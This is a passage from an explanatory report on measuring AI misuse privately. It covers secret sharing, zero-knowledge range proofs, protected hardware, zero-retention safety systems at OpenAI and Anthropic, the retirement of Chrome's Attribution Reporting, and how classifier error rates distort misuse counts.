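Server A receives only the 7 and the 3. The 7 could be part of a 1 (if the other piece is 5) or part of a 0 (if the other piece is 4). The browser picked the 7 at random, so it is equally likely in both cases and server A cannot use it to tell which is true. Each server adds up its own column and passes on only the sum. The sums, 10 and 2, add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, the correct number of purchases.

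A real system needs a much larger modulus, because in this example twelve purchases would look like one. The browser also encrypts each piece for one of the servers and gives both encrypted pieces to the shop, which can't read either.

### Checking a number that nobody can see

A hacked browser could split a 9 instead of a 1, and the pieces would look just as random. Each report therefore includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the servers that the number is within a limit without revealing the number.

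The proof uses the number's binary digits. A digit b is 0 or 1 exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0, and the servers can check this equation using their pieces without learning b. A number with seven binary digits can't be larger than 127, so checking all seven digits also shows that the number is within that limit.

W3C explains that the servers can only check that a report's total is below a power of two. If a shop sets a maximum of $100, the next power of two is 128, so the servers would accept a false report of $127. They would accept the same report if the maximum were $64, even though $127 is almost double that. W3C therefore recommends a maximum just below a power of two, such as 127. A browser can still report a $70 purchase that never happened, because the check doesn't show that the report is true.

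The servers must also reject any report they have already counted, since a shop could otherwise resubmit the same batch many times and average the results to remove the noise. Each report has a random identifier that lets the servers recognise copies.

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) Extensions for the Attribution API* (Thomson, 2026) proposes that each report state how much ε the browser allowed for it, which the servers use to determine how much noise to add. If only one server added the noise, a dishonest operator could leave it out. The servers could generate the noise jointly, but this is often inefficient with only two servers, so Thomson also suggests that each add the full amount. If both do, the noise in a count of purchases at an ε of 1 has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.4.

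W3C guarantees that individual reports stay private as long as at least one of the two operators is honest. If both are dishonest, they can combine their pieces and read every report. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the result, which either operator can corrupt alone. If server B gave its sum as 6 instead of 2, the total in the example would be five purchases instead of one. A shop might notice a total higher than its sales, but a regulator has no similar record of AI misuse to check a total against.

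### When the developer can read the conversations

These designs add little when the developer already has the conversations in readable form. Anthropic, for example, keeps the prompts and replies of people on its consumer plans for safety purposes, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. Splitting its misuse counts between two servers would hide numbers it already knew, so users would gain no privacy from Anthropic, and the total could be noisier.

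Protected hardware could help if a regulator wanted to use its own misuse classifier. Without such hardware, the regulator would have to collect the conversations, or give the developer the classifier and trust the developer to run it unchanged. The developer could instead load the conversations into the hardware, which would output only noisy totals, and the attestation would show that the regulator's classifier had processed them. But the attestation couldn't show that the developer had loaded every conversation, so the regulator would still have to trust the developer to do that.

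### Google's Recorder app

Google's Recorder app transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Google wanted to know what people use it for without being able to read their transcripts. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the system that it built for such questions:

1. The phone receives an encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the upload, the ε and δ they must use, and how many times they may use it. The phone checks that the policy and the key service's software are in a public log, so Google can't secretly apply looser rules to one person.
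2. The phone encrypts the transcript and uploads it with the policy.
3. The key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to the programs that the policy allows.
4. Inside the hardware, a small version of Google's Gemma model reads each transcript separately and assigns it a topic, such as reminders or business meetings.
5. Another program limits how much each upload can add, sums the topics and adds noise. Google gets the result only after the key service has recorded that the uploads were used.

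Google has published the code for the key service and the processing programs. Anyone can compile it and compare its fingerprint with the one in the log. Outsiders therefore don't need Google's cooperation to check which programs could open the transcripts.

According to Google Research, the system uses some transcripts from people who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and produced a chart of topics with an ε of 1. Google was still presenting Recorder as its real-world example in June 2026.

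Google Research describes this ε as protecting each user, but Cheu and colleagues explain that it applies to each upload separately. If a phone sent ten transcripts for one analysis, its owner would have only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Google could prevent this by limiting how often phones upload, and it planned to let the system combine one person's uploads before adding noise.

A regulator would need to change other parts of the system before using it to count misuse. The access policy doesn't specify the question that the model answers. Omitting it is safe for privacy, because the noise hides any one upload whatever the question is. But an outsider who checked the policy couldn't tell whether the model had looked for "requests for text meant to trick a real person into paying" or for any mention of scams, so a policy for counting misuse would have to include the question.

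The system can also set the contribution cap automatically, by estimating from a sample the level that 83% of uploads don't exceed. This is reasonable for measuring what a typical person records. But in the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 fraud accounts had only one harmful event, so this method would most likely set the cap at 1 and miss most of the events.

The privacy protection also has limits. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker doesn't cooperate with Google, and they acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, which are clues an operator can observe from outside, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on schedule.

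The version in Recorder used a model with only 4 billion parameters, which may be enough to recognise a business meeting but not to distinguish a fraudster from a novelist writing about fraud. Google planned to support larger models and private clustering like Urania's.

### Businesses that don't let developers keep their data

Some businesses use AI models with zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. The developer can still run a misuse classifier on each request and add one to a count before deleting the text. It could count requests for malware this way, but it couldn't link one request to another.

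Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then ask in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might show that someone is preparing a cyberattack, which a count based on separate requests would miss.

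Anthropic's solution was to keep more data. Since 9 June 2026, it has by default kept prompts and answers for at least 30 days when businesses use its most capable models, including businesses that previously had zero retention. It then deletes the data automatically unless the data is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2.

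Thirty days is long enough to detect many attacks but short for producing statistics. A developer with only 30 days of data couldn't wait until the end of a quarter to count the quarter's fraud. It could also compare old and new definitions of fraud only on conversations it hadn't yet deleted.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. The customer can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff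 can review and report them.

OpenAI was already testing the system with some customers in August, and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. By early December there was no clear public sign of either. Without the paper, outsiders can't judge what prevents OpenAI's staff from seeing the conversations while the automated systems process them. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses protected hardware and attestation as ways to run such checks. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. A developer has to update its misuse classifiers as attackers change their methods, and each update changes the fingerprint that customers would need to check.

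Two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar option for businesses that couldn't accept its 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that these businesses can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. The alerts contain no prompts or answers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public beta started in November.

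| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In the customer's cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who gets the alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees the category and severity |
| Status | In force since June 2026 | Public beta since November 2026 | Preview in August 2026 |

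Both new systems are designed to stop misuse, and neither company has said it will use them to produce statistics for regulators. OpenAI could do so fairly easily, because it can already count alerts by category and severity. It could add noise to the number of severe cyber alerts in a quarter and report the result. But its staff couldn't check whether the alerts were correct unless customers shared the conversations, and customers with a good explanation would have more reason to share. The figure would also leave out consumer ChatGPT plans, which The Next Web notes the system doesn't cover.

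It is less clear who could count the alerts in Anthropic's system, because they go directly to customers. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, so a regulator might have to ask Amazon or Google for the figures. Anthropic gives cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials as examples of what the system looks for, so ordinary scams might not produce an alert.

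The W3C design could be useful here, with business customers in place of browsers. Suppose 500 businesses each had up to seven cyber alerts in a quarter, 600 in total. Each business could split its count between two servers, with a proof that the count was no higher than 7. Each server would add noise with a standard deviation of about 10, or about 14 combined, to hide everything one business contributed at an ε of 1. The regulator would get a total close to 600, and neither it nor the developer would learn which businesses had alerts. A business could still report 0 when its true count was 5.

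### An industry total without company figures

Developers could also use secret sharing to hide their figures from a regulator. Suppose three of them found 1,200, 300 and 4,500 fraud accounts in a quarter. Each developer splits its number into two pieces that add up to it modulo 10,000, and sends one piece to each of two independent organisations, perhaps a university and a national statistics office.

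| | Piece for the university | Piece for the statistics office | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 8,431 | 2,769 | 1,200 |
| Developer B | 5,120 | 5,180 | 300 |
| Developer C | 1,966 | 2,534 | 4,500 |
| Sum modulo 10,000 | 5,517 | 483 | 6,000 |

The regulator receives the two sums and learns that there were 6,000 fraud accounts. As long as at least one of the organisations is honest, the regulator can't work out each developer's count from the pieces. The organisations would add noise to protect individual users before passing on their sums.

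This could be a little more accurate than adding up separate noisy counts. With five developers and an ε of 1, it would lower the standard deviation of the noise in the total from about 3 to about 2. The difference could matter for a severe category with four accounts at each developer, but not for a fraud category with thousands of accounts.

The total can still reveal something about the companies. Developer A can subtract its own 1,200 and learn that the others had about 4,800 between them. If A and B shared their figures, they could work out C's almost exactly. The noise is large enough to hide one account but not a company with 4,500 of them. Enough noise to hide a company that size would make the total useless, so this method works better with many developers of similar size than with three.

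This secrecy prevents the regulator from seeing where a problem is. Suppose fraud at developer A rises from 1,200 accounts to 3,200 after a safeguard fails. In the same quarter, developer C changes its misuse classifier, and its count falls from 4,500 to 2,500. The total is still 6,000, so the regulator sees no change. It can't ask A about the safeguard or C about the classifier, because it doesn't know that either count moved. It also couldn't spot a developer that reported zero every quarter, even with a proof that each count was between 0 and some maximum, because zero is within that range.

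Developers could instead give the regulator their separate figures in confidence, and the regulator could publish only the total. That would be simpler and would let the regulator ask these questions. Secret sharing makes sense mainly if developers would otherwise refuse to report, perhaps because they fear a regulator would leak their figures or use them in an investigation. Anthropic already publishes the number of accounts it has banned, so at least some totals aren't that sensitive.

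Whichever method the regulator chose, an industry total would count some people more than once. Suppose the three people behind the parcel scam have 20 accounts with one developer, 10 with another and 5 with a third. Each developer reports its own accounts correctly, and the total is 35. The total could also rise even if the number of fraudsters didn't. If 1,000 people with one account each started using a second chatbot for their scams, the industry total would go from 1,000 to 2,000.

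To remove these duplicates, developers would need a shared identifier for each person, such as a phone number. They could compare scrambled versions of the numbers, but a fraudster could use a different number for each service. A shared identifier would also link a person's activity across companies, much as third-party cookies did.

Cloud services can cause double counting too. If a business uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, both Amazon and Anthropic might report the same alert. A regulator could avoid this by requiring only one of the companies to report alerts from each type of deployment, which would be much easier than finding out whether two accounts belong to the same person.

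## How the advertising systems performed and why Chrome withdrew them

In tests, Chrome's system counted purchases accurately for large ad campaigns but much less accurately for small ones. Few companies used it, and Google began shutting it down in December 2025. Some of the likely reasons would also apply to reports on AI misuse, but the most important one probably wouldn't.

### Accuracy in Google's tests

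In 2023, two teams at Google tested how much the noise and caps would distort ad totals. They used simulated data and logs of past ads, not live reports from Chrome, so their results don't show how often Chrome matched a purchase to the right ad.

Dawson and colleagues used two public datasets from the ad company Criteo, one with nearly 16 million clicks over 90 days and the other with about 16 million ad impressions over 30 days. They counted purchases in nested groups, for example by seller, then by country, then by device type.

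The error in each count was the difference between the published and true counts, divided by the true count or by 10, whichever was larger. If a group had 50 purchases and the published number was 53, the error was 6%. If it had 2 and the published number was 5, the error was 30% instead of 150%. Without the minimum of 10, tiny groups would dominate the average, and an empty group would have no defined error. The overall error was the square root of the average squared error.

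With ε at 4, the best method had an average error of about 10% on clicks and 19% on impressions. Using fewer, coarser groups reduced the error on impressions to 12%. In a group with fewer than ten purchases, an error of 10% means the count was off by about one purchase.

These averages give every group at the same level equal weight, and Dawson and colleagues point out that groups with no purchases can dominate them. The few groups with most of the sales would have far smaller percentage errors. To see how much size matters, take the shop that counts each purchase in three totals, with noise of about 4.2/ε purchases in each. Its typical errors would be:

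| Purchases in the group | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.11% | 0.03% |

A campaign with 1,000 purchases gets a usable count at any of these settings, but one with ten purchases needs a high ε, which means weak privacy.

Dawson and colleagues describe the error as small when ε is around 16, but that setting allows a result to be almost nine million times as likely with a purchase in the data as without it. They tested only the easiest task, counting at most one purchase per ad. They expected measuring the value of purchases, or counting several per ad, to need an even larger ε.

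### Choosing the limits

A shop could reduce the error by choosing its settings well. *Summary Reports Optimization in the Privacy Sandbox Attribution Reporting API* (Aksu, Ghazi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gift shop that wants to know how many items it sold and for how much. The shop counts at most two purchases per ad, so each can use half of Chrome's contribution cap, or 32,768 units. It divides these units equally between items and dollars, and counts at most two items and $30 per purchase.

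A customer then buys three items for $21. The browser reports the maximum of 16,384 units for items and 70% of that, or 11,469, for the value. It puts the remaining 4,915 under a third label. Every purchase therefore adds 32,768 units, so the shop can estimate the number of purchases by adding the totals for the three labels and dividing by 32,768.

The best dollar limit depends on the size of the campaign. Suppose one purchase in ten is worth $99 and the rest are below $30. At an ε of 4, a limit of $30 gives noise with a standard deviation of about $42, while a limit of $99 raises it to $140. In a campaign with ten purchases, the lower limit cuts off only $69, so it gives a more accurate total. In a campaign with 1,000 purchases, the lower limit cuts off $6,900, so the higher limit gives a much more accurate total.

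Aksu and colleagues wrote a program that chose the limits and the split from earlier data. They compared it with a simple rule that split the allowance equally and set each limit at a fixed percentile. They tested both on the Criteo clicks, about 100,000 real-estate conversions, about 30,000 travel conversions and three synthetic datasets, with ε from 1 to 64. The program had "substantially lower error" on both the real and the synthetic data. The difference in error varied with the data and with ε, because the simple rule didn't adjust its limits to the amount of noise.

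The program needs past data without noise or caps. Advertisers had such data from cookies, but a campaign that started after cookies disappeared would have had none. Aksu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that limits chosen from enough past data work almost as well as the best possible ones if the new data follow the same pattern. The pattern may change, for example if a shop sets its limits in October and Christmas shoppers then spend more.

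An AI developer would have the past data, but it couldn't simply tune its settings to the exact counts it was about to publish. Dawson and colleagues warn that doing so can leak private information, so they based their settings on noisy counts from an earlier period. Fraud can also change faster than shopping, so a cap based on a quiet quarter could be far too low for the next one.

### A fifth of page loads

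In November 2025, Attribution Reporting ran on about 20% of page loads in Chrome, according to a Chrome engineer's notice about retiring the system (Lin, 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*). Private Aggregation, a related system for totals such as how many people an ad had reached, ran on about 3%, according to a separate notice about its retirement (Turner, 2025, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*).

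A fifth of page loads sounds like wide adoption, but Lin explains that a small number of ad companies' scripts, installed on a large number of sites, accounted for it. The share was still 19.7% in June 2026, about six months after the date on which Google had planned to stop computing the totals. Many scripts evidently kept calling Chrome's system whether or not anyone could get a total from it. (Attribution Reporting also produced reports on single ads, so some of these calls may still have been useful.)

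In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) independently measured adoption of Privacy Sandbox, Google's full set of tools for replacing third-party cookies. Every week from June 2025 to January 2026, their software visited the 10,000 most popular websites from a server in Europe, accepted cookies where it could, and recorded which of the tools each page used.

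In January, Attribution Reporting was found on about 21% of the sites where the software had accepted cookies, and Private Aggregation was almost never used. Of the 265 organisations that had enrolled to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week and 41 in the last. The two company counts may be too low, because Chrome often didn't show which company had called Attribution Reporting.

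Grib and colleagues conclude that companies were abandoning the tools well before Google announced their retirement in October 2025. But the study began two months after Google had dropped its last plan to ask users about cookies, so it can't show whether use would have grown if Chrome had been phasing cookies out.

### The shutdown

Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire Attribution Reporting, Private Aggregation and most of the other tools. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) attributes the decision to "low levels of adoption" and to what companies had told Google about the tools' expected value. Lin and Turner give two more specific reasons. They expected use to fall further because Chrome was keeping third-party cookies, and most other browser makers had shown no interest in adopting the systems. Microsoft's Edge supported Attribution Reporting,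 but Web Platform DX's *Attribution reporting* lists no support in Firefox or Safari.

Google withdrew the aggregation service first. It told the service's users that it would stop computing totals by late December 2025, and that they could use debugging reports until Chrome removed the remaining parts.

Removing the code took longer. In November 2025, the engineers who approve changes to Chrome agreed to deprecate Attribution Reporting, meaning websites should stop using it, but not yet to remove it. One of them considered removal risky while a fifth of page loads still used it. In June 2026, Lin proposed removing it gradually. Chrome 150 would start rejecting calls to the system, and Chrome 152 would replace the working code with a stub, a small piece of code that only keeps old scripts from breaking.

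Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the notes for the version released on 25 August, lists Private Aggregation as "deprecated and removed". Google's *Chrome 153* (2026), from two weeks later, lists Attribution Reporting under removals but describes the removal as planned. Part of Attribution Reporting may therefore have remained in Chrome after that, but without the aggregation service it could no longer give advertisers noisy totals.

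### Who controls the replacement

Apple's AdAttributionKit, which gives less detail about smaller groups, is still running. Apple also requires apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps, so advertisers on iPhones have fewer alternatives than in Chrome.

On the web, the main successor is the W3C draft. Chavez writes that Google will keep working on it with other browser makers, drawing on feedback from companies that used Attribution Reporting. Lin says one reason for removing Attribution Reporting is to concentrate on the draft. The draft is not final, and in Chrome it would have to compete with cookies, as Attribution Reporting did.

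Critics object that such systems put browser makers in control of measurement. An ad company can design its own cookie-based measurement, but under the W3C draft the browser would decide how much privacy budget each site gets and when to return an empty report. This is more worrying for Google's competitors because Google sells ads as well as making Chrome. PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails* notes that Google's April 2025 decision on cookies came five days after an American court ruled it a monopoly in a case about advertising technology. The ruling helps explain why competitors would be reluctant to depend on Google for their sales figures, though the timing doesn't show that the ruling caused the decision.

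Supporters can reply that a shared standard gives any one company less control than Chrome's system gave Google. The draft's editors come from Google, Mozilla and Meta, its rules are public, and two separate organisations would add up the reports. A W3C standard could also address Apple's recorded concerns about Attribution Reporting, which were interoperability and "venue", the forum in which Google was developing it.

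This answers only part of the objection. A public standard lets everyone see the rules, but each browser maker still chooses its budgets and can drop the system later, as Google dropped its own. Google and Meta both sell a great deal of advertising, so a small ad company may not find their joint control much more reassuring than Google's alone.

### Which problems would carry over to misuse reports

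Chrome's system probably failed mainly because cookies survived. Advertisers could keep using a familiar method that gave them exact figures about individual people, so they had little reason to switch to noisy totals. Grib and colleagues found that about 75% of websites still used ordinary long-lasting third-party cookies. In the second quarter of 2025, Google also summarised feedback that some of its tools were less useful while cookies remained (Google, 2025).

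A regulator wouldn't have this problem, because it can make a reporting format compulsory, as California did with crisis notices and the EU did with content moderation. It can also require every developer in its jurisdiction to report, whereas Google couldn't make Apple or Mozilla adopt its system. But a legal duty to report doesn't ensure that anyone uses the reports. Developers could keep sending them anyway, much as scripts kept calling Attribution Reporting in 2026.

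Complexity could be a problem for both ad measurement and AI misuse reporting. To get a good total from Chrome, an ad company had to enrol, design labels, choose limits, divide its allowance and pick an ε, and a poor choice could ruin the result. Grib and colleagues blame the low adoption partly on technically complex tools that required companies to change how they worked.

The data offer some support for the idea that simpler tools are adopted more. The only widely used tool, found on about half of the sites, was a new type of cookie that keeps a separate copy for each website. A company could adopt it by adding one word to its existing cookies. But it also worked in other browsers and did a different job from the other tools, so simplicity alone can't explain its success. A regulator could spare developers most of the choices by setting one ε, one privacy unit and one cap for everyone,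 though its own staff would then need to understand those settings.

Hidden limits would make reports hard to interpret too. When purchases exceeded Chrome's cap, the shop received empty reports that it couldn't distinguish from real ones. Chrome also limited how many ads and conversions a company could record. If a shop's reported total fell by 10%, the shop might have sold less, or its customers might have reached a limit more often. A regulator would face the same uncertainty if a developer reported a fall in fraud without disclosing how many events its cap had removed. A reporting rule could require the developer to publish a noisy estimate of that number.

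Small groups would be harder to deal with. An advertiser with ten purchases a day can wait and count a month's worth, but a regulator may not want to wait when ten accounts ask for help with a weapon. Combining those ten with a thousand fraud accounts would hide the weapon cases. The regulator could ask for fewer breakdowns, which helped in Google's tests, or accept a larger ε for the most serious categories.

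It isn't clear how much any of these three problems contributed to the failure of Chrome's system. Google didn't mention noise or hidden limits in its announcement, and the system might have failed even if it had been simple and accurate, because cookies were cheap and exact.

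## How accurate a count of AI misuse could be

The noise that protects users would usually be one of the smallest errors in a misuse count. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, and 10,000 of them use its model for fraud. Its misuse classifier has a recall of 80%, so it flags 8,000 of these accounts. It also has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags 99,990 of the other 99,990,000 accounts. The developer would count 107,990 fraud accounts, almost eleven times the true number. Noise with an ε of 1 would typically change that count by one or two.

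Other errors can come from almost every step between the user's conversation and the published number:

| Source of error | Example | Effect on a true count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The wording also covers 5,000 novelists and staff trainers | 5,000 too many |
| Classifier | 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate | About 98,000 too many |
| Sampling | The developer checks one million accounts at random | Typically off by 1,000, even with a perfect classifier |
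| Cap | Each account counts once | None here, though a count of events could lose most of them |
| Noise | ε of 1 | Typically off by one or two |
| Threshold | The developer withholds counts below 15 | None |
| Coverage | Other people commit the same fraud with models the developer can't observe | Unknown |

W3C's draft on ad measurement is similar. In it, W3C calls the noise "a known quantity", but warns that failed scripts, lost reports and bot filters that misclassify customers could add an unknown amount of error. An AI developer could likewise calculate the size of the noise before looking at any conversations, because it depends only on ε and the cap. But it can't work out the classifier's errors without checking some of the labels against the conversations.

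### Correcting for the classifier

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that label text. Let θ be the true share of accounts that commit fraud, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The classifier flags a share r of the fraud accounts and a share f of the others, so the share of all accounts that it flags is

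p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

This is the same as p = f + (r − f)θ. Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f)

In the example, p is 0.0010799, so θ is (0.0010799 − 0.001)/(0.8 − 0.001), or 0.0001. That is 10,000 of the 100 million accounts. In effect, the developer subtracts 100,000 expected false alarms from the 107,990 flags and divides the remaining 7,990 by 0.799. (It subtracts ten false alarms too many, because it treats every account as harmless. Dividing by 0.799 instead of 0.8 makes up for this.)

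The correction gives the developer the right total without showing which of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. It also makes random errors slightly larger, raising the standard deviation of the noise from about 1.4 to about 1.7. Even if the false-positive rate is exactly 0.1%, the number of false alarms also varies by chance, which gives the corrected count a typical error of about 400.

### A small mistake in the false-positive rate

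Suppose the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.12%. The classifier now flags 119,988 harmless accounts as well as the 8,000 fraudulent ones. The developer subtracts 100,000 from the total of 127,988, divides by 0.799 and gets about 35,000, three and a half times the true number.

If the true rate were 0.09%, the same calculation would give about −2,500. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, and sets negative results to zero. A regulator that received a zero might conclude that there was no fraud, even though 10,000 accounts were committing it.

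A mistake about recall would matter much less. If the classifier caught only 70% of the fraud accounts instead of the assumed 80%, the corrected count would be about 8,700. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at Pinterest (2026), explains why the false-positive rate matters most when violations are rare. The image-sharing platform estimates what share of the content people see breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are of such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positive labels wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its instructions for the labelling model mainly to avoid false positives.

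Very low recall can make a count useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught about 20% of the kinds of failure that occurred, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No formula can recover the true number from zero flags, so a developer that reports no misuse may just have a classifier that can't recognise it.

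### Comparing one year with the next

A regulator may be able to measure a change in the amount of fraud more accurately than the amount itself. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper about drug discovery, shows that if a classifier has the same error rates in two samples, subtracting one result from the other cancels the false positives. Suppose the number of fraud accounts rises from 10,000 to 12,000 in a year while the total number of accounts stays the same. The classifier flags about 1,600 more accounts, and dividing by 0.799 gives an increase of 2,000. The estimate barely changes if the false-positive rate was really 0.12% in both years.

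But the error rates have to stay the same. If the false-positive rate went from 0.100% to 0.102%, the corrected count would rise by about 2,500 without any new fraud. A classifier update could easily cause a change that small, and so could a change in honest use, such as more banks using the chatbot to write fraud warnings.

In many of Pinterest's policy areas, Dobi and colleagues attribute day-to-day changes less to sampling error than to inconsistent labelling and shifts in what people post. When a figure changes sharply, they label the same items again and have experts check those that affected the result most. A developer could likewise run its old and new classifiers on the same accounts, as it would after a change of definition.

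### Checking only some accounts

A large language model may be too expensive to run on every conversation. If the developer instead checked one million accounts chosen at random, the sample would include about 100 of the 10,000 fraud accounts, and that number would vary by about 10 through chance. The developer would have to multiply its count by 100 to estimate the national total, so even with a perfect classifier, the estimate would typically be off by 1,000. The classifier in the example would also produce about 1,000 false alarms in the sample, and random variation in their number would raise the typical error to about 4,100.

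Pinterest reduces this error by sampling suspicious items more often. An existing model gives each item a risk score, and the system is more likely to choose items with high scores and many views. It then gives those items less weight in the estimate, so that the extra sampling doesn't bias the result. For the same number of labels, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations in three policy areas.

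Suppose the AI developer has an older classifier that flags a million accounts as suspicious, including 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent ones. The developer checks half a million of these and half a million of the other 99 million accounts. Each suspicious account in the sample stands for two accounts, and each of the others stands for 198. With perfect labels, the typical error falls from 1,000 to about 630. Nearly all of this error comes from the 2,000 fraudulent accounts that the older classifier missed, because only about ten of them would be in the sample and each one adds 198 to the estimate.

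With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in these three areas. Outsiders can see how well it measures changes, but Pinterest doesn't publish how common violations of its sensitive policies are, and a regulator would probably want to know both.

### Five cases instead of 10,000

The noise matters much more in rare categories. Suppose five accounts ask for help with a biological weapon and the classifier is perfect, so noise is the only error. With ε at 1, the noise again has a standard deviation of about 1.4 at a cap of 1 and about 14 at a cap of 10. If each account had one event, the published count at the higher cap would be zero or less about a third of the time.

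| | 10,000 cases | 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Typical noise with a cap of 1 | 0.01% of the true count | 27% of the true count |
| Typical noise with a cap of 10 | 0.14% of the true count | 280% of the true count |
| False alarms at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |

With a real classifier, false alarms would still be the larger problem. Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 100 of them, twenty times the number of real cases. But staff could review 100 flagged accounts, and the developer could count only the cases they confirmed.

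Some privacy designs would remove these cases altogether. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes hiding rare categories in language model logs because those are the most likely to identify someone. In a simulation with 1,000 users, the system hid any category with a share below 1%. The fraud in this example involves 0.01% of accounts, so a regulator using that setting would see neither the fraud nor the weapons.

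### Splitting the count by region

If the developer divides its users into fifty regions of equal size, each region has two million accounts, 200 of which are used for fraud. The classifier flags about 160 of these and 2,000 harmless ones. Random variation in the number of false alarms gives the corrected count a typical error of about 56 accounts, or 28%, compared with 4% nationally. The noise added for privacy is still only about 1.7 accounts.

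The false-positive rate may also differ between regions. If the classifier is less accurate in one region's language and its false-positive rate there is 0.12%, the corrected count for that region would be about 700 instead of 200. The regulator might then send investigators to a region where fraud was no more common than elsewhere. To avoid this, the developer would have to measure the false-positive rate separately for each language, which would require checking many more accounts.

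In the weapons category, at least 45 of the 50 regions have no cases. With a perfect classifier and a cap of 1, noise alone would make about 12 of those regions show a count of 1 or more. A regulator would learn more from the national figure.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated

Developers have published estimates for some rare categories. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

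The share of users is higher partly because someone who mentions suicide in one of 200 messages counts as a whole user but only as one message in 200. Only the figure for messages includes implicit signs. If OpenAI had included them in both figures, the share of users would probably have been higher than 0.15%.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the results. It accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases, but it didn't publish its system's recall or false-positive rate. Suppose the 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users the system flagged, and recall is 80%. With no false positives, the true share would be about 0.19%, or 1.5 million people a week. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people.

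OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This isn't an error rate for the estimates, because the clinicians weren't judging whether users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. But it suggests that experts might also disagree about some of the users, in which case even a careful human check would leave some uncertainty.

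Newer figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for cases where the AI might weaken people's grip on reality or their control over their own decisions. In 0.076% of conversations, there was a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. These aren't estimates of misuse, because the researchers excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent.

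With 1.5 million conversations, the sampling error in the 0.076% labelled severe is only about 6% of that figure either way. The margins of error that Sharma and colleagues published cover only sampling error. If their classifier had a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the conversations it labelled severe would be mistakes. They checked its labels against human ones, and more than 95% were within one level on a four-level scale. But a moderate case labelled severe would pass that check and still add to the count of severe cases. They also found that the cheaper model they used for initial screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so about a tenth never reached the main classifier.

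### Published error rates

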